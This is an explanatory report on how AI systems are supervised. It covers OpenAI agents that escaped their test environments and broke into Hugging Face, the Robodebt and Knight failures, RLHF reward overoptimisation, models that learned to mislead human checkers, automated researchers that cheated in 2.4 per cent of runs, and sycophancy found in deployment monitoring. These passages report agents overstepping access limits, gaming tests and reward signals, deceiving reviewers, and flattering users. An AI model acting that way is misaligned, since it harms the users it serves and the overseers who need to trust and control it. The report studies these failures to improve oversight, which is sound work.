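At OpenAI, people saw parts of the problem weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. The company's own accounts give the dates:

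- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, through which agents that were supposed to work separately could share information. It also saw agents reach the internet when they shouldn't have.
- **June 27:** a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and knew that agents were using the message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.
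- **July 5:** a second alert led staff to find that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found.
- **July 7:** the hacking tests resumed, and agents got back onto the internet the next day.

The break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11. The leaders who handled the July 5 alert didn't grasp the significance of the message board, although colleagues had known about it for weeks. They treated the problem as a security fault and competently closed the gap. But the agents were still trying to pass the test by forbidden means, and they found another gap. Repairing the infrastructure didn't change what the agents were pursuing, so someone must also be responsible for supervising a system's objective.

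An alert from a hacking test is also easy to explain away, since the models are supposed to be attacking something. This may help explain the advice on June 27. At the time, a run continued until someone decided to stop it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The warnings about Robodebt came earliest and took longest to have any effect. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging income in this way would be unlawful without new legislation. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal cancelled debts that relied on averaging. The government didn't challenge those rulings in court, where a judge could have settled the question, and kept applying the method to everyone else. It conceded the point only in November 2019, in a case before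 the Federal Court, and later refunded the money.

The appeals worked for the people who brought them, but the scheme lacked the return path that Wilson and colleagues look for.

### Time to notice

These cases suggest measuring supervision by how long it takes, after a system starts to go wrong, for someone who can act to find out. Unlike a policy that promises human oversight, this gives an organisation a number to compare with how fast the system does damage.

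Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute while the fault lasted. If the losses had built up evenly, stopping the program after five minutes would have limited them to roughly $50 million. At Tempe and over Kuwait, the harm was instantaneous, so noticing it afterwards could only help prevent later accidents. Faster systems need more frequent checks, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, so a delay that is tolerable in a benefits office would be far too long in a stock market.

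Under its new arrangements, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something worrying, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Together these limits allow an hour, which is far less than the eight days between the start of the break-in and the alert on July 19, but longer than Knight's entire accident. The company says it is also working on ways to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

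Hugging Face noticed the break-in sooner than OpenAI did. It announced on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The agents had started the previous Saturday. Hugging Face's AI-assisted detection system picked up the signs, and the company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it said would usually take days. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

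The number of days depends on which events are used to measure it. OpenAI took eight days, counting from the break-in at Hugging Face. About two weeks passed between the first note that an agent left for others, on May 12, and the internal team's observation in late May. OpenAI got an alert one day after agents gained administrator access on June 26. A company that chose its own starting point could make its supervision look much better or worse.

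Organisations also have to act on the problems they notice. Government lawyers knew of Robodebt's faults before the scheme started, but it still ran for more than four years. OpenAI got its alert on July 19, and on July 20 it connected the alert to Hugging Face and told that company, but it didn't stop all use of the model mainly responsible until July 25. So an organisation needs to record when it noticed a problem, when it understood it and when it stopped it.

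These records leave out incidents that nobody has noticed yet. If a company finds nine incidents within a day and never finds the tenth, its average detection time looks excellent because the tenth isn't counted. In July, OpenAI's record would not have included the Medicare access, because the company didn't yet know about it. Staging harmless incidents avoids this problem, much as planting errors does for reviewers. The organisation can then count how many went unnoticed for an hour, a day or a week. OpenAI plans something similar, with automated probes that regularly test whether its controls and alarms work.

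### What accident reports leave out

An inquiry starts with a failure, so it can't show how often supervision succeeds. Suppose supervisors at one company catch 99 of 100 dangerous errors, while supervisors at another catch one of two. Each company has one accident, and the two inquiry reports might read the same, although the first company's supervisors are far better at catching errors.

Accident reports rarely include cases where supervision worked. The Uber operator's earlier takeover is an exception. The system disengaged and she took control after three seconds without incident, but investigators recorded this only because the car hit someone 19 minutes later. Accident reports can therefore show that a form of supervision can fail, and often how, but they can't provide the detection rate needed for the cost calculations.

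Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The SEC's order doesn't give the number of similar messages Knight's staff received on ordinary mornings, so it's unclear how easy the 97 e-mails were to overlook. The same problem applies to the advice on June 27. If OpenAI's staff had seen 200 alerts like it in a year and the other 199 had been harmless, letting the test continue might have been a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but it would look careless if there had been only three. Judging the decision fairly requires information about the alerts that led to nothing, which inquiries seldom collect.

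OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in needs similar caution. While investigating the incident, the company improved its techniques for recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. If the current monitors include those improvements, they had an advantage that no monitor had in July. Someone would also have had to act on the alarm, and the response failed at that step on June 27.

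Claims about what a second person would have done are also uncertain. The SEC thought a simple double-check of Knight's servers could have averted the accident, and the NTSB criticised Uber for removing its second operator. Both views are plausible, but in Skitka's flight experiment pairs of students caught no more of the computer's errors than students working alone, though the second student was busy. The SEC's claim is safer, because comparing the software on eight servers is much easier than watching a road for hours.

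Who wrote the account also matters. The NTSB is independent of the companies it investigates and doesn't assign legal blame. Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying most of the findings. OpenAI wrote its own account of the Hugging Face incident and asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to investigate independently. But it limited their investigation to the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The sighting in late May and the alerts of June 27 and July 5 fall outside those dates, so the public knows about these warnings, which OpenAI failed to act on, mainly from OpenAI's own account.

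## Training experiments on keeping an AI's objective tied to human judgement

OpenAI's repairs to its test environment did not change what its agents were pursuing. Developers change an AI's objective mainly through training, and a common method starts from people's judgements of what the AI does. Training experiments can also separate causes that are hard to tell apart in accident reports, because a researcher can train the same system twice with one difference and compare the results.

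### How comparisons become a reward

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can often say which of two answers is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such comparisons to train AI systems on video games and simulated robots. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The AI acts, and software picks out pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long.
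2. A person watches each pair and chooses the better clip, which takes three to five seconds.
3. A separate model, the reward model, learns to score clips in a way that predicts the person's choices.
4. The AI practises, and training strengthens whatever earns high scores from the reward model.

The scores work like chess ratings. If one clip scores a and another scores b, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

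exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one response in ten would be random, because people make slips even when the better clip is obvious.

This takes little human time. People judged less than 1 per cent of the AI's behaviour, yet a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

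With language models, people compare written answers instead of clips, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, an early model trained this way. The developers first trained it to follow instructions, then built a reward model from human feedback and used it to train the language model further. The people who gave the feedback shaped every later answer but were off the loop when the model produced them.

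### Why a reward model goes stale

A reward model learns from people's feedback on how the AI behaved at the time, and training then changes that behaviour. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the first comparisons use answers the system gave before this training, which tend to score low. The reward model therefore has little evidence about what makes a very good answer, although training pushes the system towards such answers.

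Suppose the longer answer was better in nearly all the original comparisons. The reward model may then score longer answers higher everywhere, and the AI will soon write answers longer than any that people judged. At some point the extra length stops helping the reader, but the score keeps rising.

Christiano and colleagues saw the effect of stale feedback in the video game Pong. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model sometimes captured only part of what the game rewards, and the AI learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly. When they gathered comparisons throughout training, the AI played about as well as one trained on the game's real score.

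In that test, software that knew the real score made every comparison correctly, so careless human judges can't explain the odd play. A perfect judge consulted only at the start would not have prevented it.

### How far training can push a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training optimizes too strongly for a reward model's score. Measuring this with people would have required a great many judgements, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then selected answers that the small models scored highly and checked how the large one scored them.

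The simplest selection method, best-of-n, has the AI write n answers to a question and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger n is a harder test of the reward model, because the winning answer becomes less typical of the AI's answers.

Gao and colleagues measured that change by a distance d, the square root of a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, called the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4. The true reward, meaning the score from the model that stood in for the human, followed the curve

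R = d(α − βd)

Here α is the rate at which selection initially improves the answers, and β determines how quickly errors in the reward model reduce that improvement. The table shows the calculation for α = 1 and β = 0.1.

| Distance d | Improvement (αd) | Loss from errors (βd²) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
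| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and by d = 10 the answers are no better than those the AI gave before any selection. The small reward model's score kept climbing in the experiments, so a developer who watched only that score would have thought the answers were steadily improving. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on incomplete proxy objectives predicts a similar rise and fall.

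These values of α and β are only illustrative. The largest best-of-n test used 60,000 answers, which gives a d of about 3.2. Reaching a d of 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question. Reinforcement learning can reach a much larger d, because each step starts from the behaviour the last step produced. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward rise and then fall with reinforcement learning too.

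Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour, a common safeguard, helped no more than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Some newer methods train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, but they still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for the known bias towards long answers did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

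### What fresh feedback adds

The obvious remedy for a stale reward model is to go back to people, collect comparisons of the AI's current answers and train a new one. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should gain. For reinforcement learning, their curve is

R = d(α − β ln d)

If developers cover the same distance in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the true reward is βd ln k higher than with a single reward model. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 10, the true reward is 0.8 for one reward model, 3.6 for two in succession and 6.3 for four. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, so an eighth round of feedback adds much less than a second.

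This calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances can be added together, but Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption. Even with fresh feedback, any reward model scores some answers too highly by chance, and selecting the top scores favours those answers in every round.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic first confirmed that reward models become less reliable at high scores. They split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained an assistant against one of the two. Both reward models gave the assistant similar scores early on, but later the one used to train it gave it higher scores than the other did. To address this, they updated their reward models and assistants roughly every week with new comparisons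 from crowdworkers.

They then compared two assistants trained with the same settings and amount of data. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers from early models. The other learned from an equal mix of those comparisons, comparisons of answers that a reward model had selected, and comparisons of answers from the regularly updated assistants. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant, so the source of the data mattered as well as the amount.

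That is good evidence for refreshing feedback, but the comparison covered only helpfulness. Crowdworkers also both gave the feedback and judged the results, so the comparison shows a closer match to their judgement, which may be mistaken.

Judging also gets harder as answers improve. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted people's choices 74 per cent of the time on the early answers but only 67 per cent on answers from the updated assistants. Fresh feedback helps only if people answer the right question. An earlier assistant often told users to seek therapy when they expressed any displeasure. For safety training, crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the assistant could learn what to avoid but not what a good reply to a difficult request looked like, however much data of that kind it was given.

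Regular human feedback is also slow and expensive. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note that refreshed feedback is widely reported to beat a fixed set of comparisons by a large margin, but that open-source developers usually can't afford to keep asking people. The paper instead uses a model trained on existing comparisons to stand in for them. This model can judge the AI's latest behaviour, but querying it again won't reveal that people's views have changed or that it learned them incorrectly.

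### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Gao and colleagues treated the judge's verdict as the truth, so their experiments could not show what happens when the judge is mistaken. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by training language models in the usual way and then asking people to check the answers.

In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and checkers had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other, it wrote a program, and checkers had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked. Thirty-five experienced readers checked the arguments, and ten students who knew the programming language checked the programs. Both groups earned more for correct decisions and didn't know which answers came from the trained model.

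Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but it made people approve more of its answers. The table shows how often people caught the model's errors before and after training, on questions it got wrong both times.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Caught before training | Caught after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded by a model of evaluators without time limits | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
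| Questions, rewarded by a model of public votes on chatbots | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

After the model was trained, people caught considerably fewer than half of its wrong answers to the two-choice questions. Random guessing would have caught half, so the model's arguments were leading them away from the right option.

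The trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the few simple tests that people wrote for them. In one example, a program passed every test its checker wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent of the full set but often failed the checker's first test.

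Nobody instructed the models to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues also used the same kind of training to reward models for answers that were actually correct. Those models improved at the tasks, and their mistakes misled people far less often, so the flawed reward probably caused the first models to mislead people.

The time limit matters a great deal, though. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which take around 15 minutes to read, so people with three minutes had to rely on the model's quotations. The models were also small and are now old, which makes the percentages a poor guide to current systems. But hurried feedback does not fully explain the effect, because the reward in the first row imitated evaluators whom researchers had told to do their best with no time limit.

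Developers can't count on noticing the problem by reading a few answers, since they can make the same mistakes as other people. An automated detector that measured patterns inside a model was little better than guessing on these models, though it had worked almost perfectly on one that researchers had deliberately built to write faulty code.

### AI help for the judge

If people miss errors because finding them takes too long, another AI could help with the search. In critique, a model points out possible faults in an answer. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person chooses between the answers. Other tools split a task into parts that are easier to check, or write tests for a program.

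The search formula that Lijo used for checking AI drafts shows why this might work. If an error takes six minutes to find on average, a checker with three minutes misses it 61 per cent of the time. If a critic narrows the search to an average of two minutes, the checker misses it 22 per cent of the time. The critic has to be right fairly often, because each false criticism also uses up the checker's time and may persuade her to reject a good answer.

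Debate addresses a weakness in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which people heard only one side. An opponent could have shown that a quotation was false or pointed to the sentence that settled the question. But debate helps only if exposing a false argument is easier than defending one, and if the judge can follow the exchange.

Wen and colleagues cite encouraging results. McAleese and colleagues reported in 2024 that critic models help catch bugs in language models' output, and Khan and colleagues reported the same year that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. However, Wen and colleagues point out that most such work had not tested its methods on subtle, misleading errors. An ordinary bug is easier to catch than one that has survived training against human checkers. A critic trained on the same checkers' approval could also learn to sound right even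 when it is wrong.

Scalable oversight includes helping people supervise AI that may know more than they do. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the field as the work of aligning models smarter than humans. Researchers can study it now by having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that AI agents given this problem proposed training methods, ran the experiments and outperformed human researchers.

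### Automated researchers who correct other models

AI can also take over correcting a model once people have decided how to measure success. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that, with minimal human intervention, reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and some failures to refuse harmful requests.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested the idea on a larger scale at Anthropic. It covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small language model. The agents could see the scores and build on one another's work for up to 48 hours.

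The agents were training against a proxy objective, in this case three to five published tests for each failure, so the experimenters took several precautions:

- The score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test fails to improve. Closing 90 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third gives an ordinary average of 60 per cent, but a geometric mean of 0.
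- The experimenters rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.
- The agents never saw the questions in the tests, and the experimenters kept one test for each failure entirely secret.

The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret test for all ten failures. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and to almost all of the simulated conversations that tried to provoke bad behaviour. But when the agents had only one test to optimise for, their improvements did not generalise. This is recent evidence for the old warning about proxies, and it suggests that several different tests protect against over-optimisation better than one.

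For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 per cent.

The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could learn from each result and try again, whereas people submitted an idea and never saw how it did. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each get a score with a typical random error of three points, the luckiest will look about eight points better than it is. That error is too small to explain the result on deception, but it could matter where the gap was small. The scoring also put people's single attempts at a disadvantage,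 because a human idea that fixed all but one of the tests would have scored zero.

Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by starting 30 runs from a human proposal and letting the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Human guidance did not lead to better results.

The experimenters monitored 1,601 runs and excluded 2.4 per cent of them, or about 38, for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in case chance gave it a higher score, some built training data that imitated the test, and some concealed a step that broke the rules. The true share of runs with cheating could be higher, because the monitor that approved the agents' code ran on the same model as the agents and may have overlooked the same problems.

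The experiment therefore supports letting agents search for a fix, but people still have to decide what counts as one. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public tests, and they describe a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests and later refine the methods. If a test leaves out something people care about, the agents have no reason to preserve it.

### When careless approvals become training data

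Companies can train AI systems on what users do, as well as on the judgements of people asked to judge carefully. For instance, they can count an action as a success if the user approved it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that approvals from tired users could then teach an agent to discourage careful review. This can happen without the developer intending it, whenever users approve actions they haven't checked carefully. OpenAI released an update with a related weakness, which made GPT-4o flatter its users.

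Whether careless approvals do this depends on the kind of carelessness. If inattentive people approve everything, the approval rates for right and wrong answers move closer together. But right answers are still approved more often as long as some reviewers pay attention, so more data would help.

If inattentive reviewers judge answers by style, more data makes the training results worse. Suppose attentive reviewers approve 95 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, however well written, while inattentive reviewers approve every fluent answer and half of the clumsy ones. Once inattentive reviewers provide more than 60 per cent of the reviews, fluent wrong answers are approved more often than clumsy right ones, and training will favour the wrong answers.

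Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop but do not measure it. Wen and colleagues tested part of it in a programming experiment. They had observed that people checking programs usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests. After training, the model's faulty programs got past human checkers more often. This is direct evidence that a reward imitating shallow human checks can make a model's faulty work more likely to pass them.

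The experiment shows only part of the loop. Its reward imitated hurried checkers and did not come from the approvals of tired users at work. The trained model also did not make people less attentive, at least in the short run. They spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes.

A company with enough records could test whether users' carelessness passes into an agent trained on their approvals. It could train one copy of the agent on approvals from the beginning of users' sessions and another on approvals given after 50 or more prompts, then ask fresh reviewers to look for errors in the work of both. If the second copy's errors were harder to find, that would show the carelessness had passed into the agent.

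In the meantime, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that before training on people's approvals, developers check them against independent measures of how well those people are reviewing. For example, a developer could plant errors and leave out the approvals of anyone who had just missed one. They also propose tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue.

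### Whether people must always be asked

Researchers disagree about whether a model that predicts people's judgement could ever replace the people themselves. Such a model might seem a better guide if people are slow, expensive and easy to mislead.

Some people argue that an AI's objective must stay tied to human judgement because something counts as a human value only if people hold it, and values change, so an old record of what people wanted will eventually be wrong. They accept that verdicts made under time pressure are unreliable, so they would bring in experts from different backgrounds and give them time to deliberate and AI help in spotting contradictions. For example, an AI might draft a set of principles from people's answers to many questions, and people would then review the draft. Their objections would reveal values that the AI had missed or exceptions that people had forgotten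 to mention.

Their opponents doubt that better conditions would solve the problem. People's answers depend on how a question is framed and what they have read beforehand, and people sometimes reject their own answers on reflection. Snap judgements may also be an important part of what people value, so more deliberation may not give a truer answer. On this view, an AI should learn an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement. A committee that reviews an AI's proposals is predictable in principle, and if the AI can accurately predict its verdict, holding the meeting adds nothing. A real committee may even be easier to manipulate than a predicted one.

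Defenders of consultation reply that somebody has to check whether the prediction is accurate, and that the only way to check is to ask people. An AI might also behave well during that test and differently afterwards. The defenders accept that people could be asked less often once a model has proved accurate, which leaves a narrower disagreement about how much checking must continue.

The training experiments support continued checking. A reward model is already a prediction of what people would say, and it can be accurate on answers people have seen but wrong about those that training later produces. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, better reward models stayed reliable through more optimisation, so a very good predictor might need few checks. But average accuracy measured before training can't show that a predictor is good enough, because optimisation steers the AI towards answers the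 predictor rates too highly.

A sensible programme would therefore ask people new questions about what the system does now, especially about the cases it scores most highly. The checkers would need enough time to read each passage.

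## Observation of AI systems after release

People who judge an AI's answers during training see only the answers that researchers show them. Once the system is in use, its supervisors can also study what it does for real users, and correct it when they find a fault. The work goes round in a cycle:

1. Supervisors draw a random sample of the system's conversations or actions.
2. Another AI model, called a grader, reads each one and answers a fixed question about it, such as whether the assistant flattered the user.
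3. People review what the grader flagged.
4. Developers retrain the model, or change its written rules if the rules were at fault.
5. Supervisors test the corrected model and draw a new sample.

People are off the loop for every answer in the sample, because the user has already read it. They can still change how the system behaves later, which Baum and Laux call asynchronous control.

### One round of the cycle

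For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations with its assistant, Claude, from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000 conversations, and in about 38,000 of those the user wanted advice on what to do in their own life. A grader then looked for sycophancy, such as agreeing that a user's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing one side of the story.

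The grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Anthropic started with relationships because they were a much more common topic than spirituality and accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations.

Staff then looked for what triggered the behaviour. Users pushed back against Claude's view in 21 per cent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 per cent in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations where users pushed back and 9 per cent of those where they didn't. Anthropic therefore invented relationship scenarios that imitated the ways people push back, and used them to train its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

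Anthropic checked the result by giving the new models the first part of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and grading what they wrote next. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and was also less sycophantic in other domains.

Pushback explains little of the original problem, though. If the rates of 18 and 9 per cent applied in every domain, the extra pushback would raise sycophancy about relationships only from 10.4 to 10.9 per cent, far short of 25. It may matter more that the model hears only one side of a quarrel. The check also used conversations that earlier models had got wrong, which may favour a newer model. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say how much the new training data contributed, because so much else changes between models. Grading a fresh random sample of Opus 4.7's own conversations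 would better test whether users now get franker advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The same fault appeared in OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind, an update to the ChatGPT model GPT-4o released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

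| Check before release | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good | No test used to approve releases tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not block the release | They mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | It measured approval, which flattery can win |
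| Expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | They worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward in training, which helped weaken the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' approval therefore helped to train the model and then to decide whether it was ready. The user trial was a poor check on this change because a fault that pleased people could survive both training and the trial.

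By Sunday, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its standing instructions, which reduced the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even though OpenAI responded quickly, a fault that lasted five days could reach a great many of them.

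The company then said that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trials looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

A sycophancy test checks for a fault that OpenAI already knows about. Letting testers block a release when they feel uneasy about it could catch faults that nobody has thought to measure, but it would also block some good updates. OpenAI would need to record how often the testers' doubts prove right, just as an office needs to know how often its reviewers wrongly override an AI system.

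### What values Claude expresses

Sycophancy was a known risk, and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Supervisors can find behaviour that nobody has predicted by starting from the conversations and seeing what they contain. Anthropic argues that this is necessary because nobody can be certain that a model will keep to the values its developers trained it to express.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer required judgement as well as facts. A Claude model then listed the values in each answer, meaning any consideration about what is good or right that appeared to influence the answer. It identified 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4 per cent of conversations), professionalism (22.9) and transparency (17.4). People who checked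 a sample found the model's labels accurate 98.8 per cent of the time.

The rarest values were the most useful for supervision. "Dominance" and "amorality" mostly appeared at rates of about 0.01 per cent, or roughly 30 conversations each. Some of these conversations looked like jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to bypass its safeguards, and the researchers passed them to Anthropic's safety teams. However, to protect privacy, the method discards anything that appears in only one or a few conversations, so the results omit the rarest faults.

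A list of values also can't show whether the answers were good. An answer can be thorough but wrong, and a flattering one might count as encouraging. In conversations where Claude supported a value the user had stated, it expressed the same value 20.1 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this was appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy.

### Conversations that leave users less in charge

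Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. They searched for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, or in which users left moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

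| Finding | Share of conversations | Number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 1 in 300 | about 5,000 |

In one group of severe cases, users described elaborate plots against them and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". In another group, people sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. At a rate of 0.076 per cent, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 severe cases.

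Sharma and colleagues applied the same grading to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, and those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, and these users often said they regretted it. Ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know they had been misled.

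The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer. Still, the finding is a strong reason not to rely on ratings alone to detect such harm, and it is consistent with the training experiments in which models learned to win approval for wrong answers. Anthropic had trained a reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but selecting the answers it scored highest did not greatly change how common harmful ones were on 360 prompts designed to provoke such behaviour.

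The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Possible explanations include changes in the models, in who leaves ratings, and in how willing those people are to confide in an AI.

*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) uses a Stanford collection of 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, with an average of about 250 conversations each. The collection makes it possible to follow one person from week to week, which a study of separate conversations can't do. Like accident reports, it starts from cases of harm, so it can't show how common such harm is.

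Even within one conversation, the warning signs may be far apart. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) tested six assistants against the standards of support workers. Two Claude models met the standards in 68 to 97 per cent of conversations when the signs of distress appeared close together, but in 59 to 87 per cent when they were spread out. If a grader has the same difficulty, it will overlook the cases the assistant handled badly.

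### What a clean sample can rule out

As with an office's random audits, supervisors who find no failures in n random samples can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean samples needed | Failures a day at that rate, in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,000 |

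These figures hold only if the grader never misses a failure. If it catches 90 per cent of them, the last row requires about 333,000 samples. The count also restarts with each new version of the model, since clean samples from the old GPT-4o were no evidence of how the April update would behave.

A sample with no failures can also miss a problem that affects one group of users. If 1 per cent of conversations are in a particular language, a random sample of 300,000 will include about 3,000 in that language. If none of those shows a failure, supervisors can rule out only failure rates above 1 in 1,000 for its speakers, a limit 100 times weaker than the one for users as a whole.

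### Why most flags can be wrong

Graders make it possible to examine hundreds of thousands of conversations, but when failures are rare, even an accurate grader raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is bad, and a grader catches 90 per cent of bad conversations but wrongly flags 0.4 per cent of good ones. Among a million conversations, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
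|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good | 4,000 | 995,900 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 4,090 flagged conversations, or about 2 per cent, are harmful. People would spend about 340 hours reading them all at five minutes each, and the vigilance experiments suggest that they would miss some of the 90.

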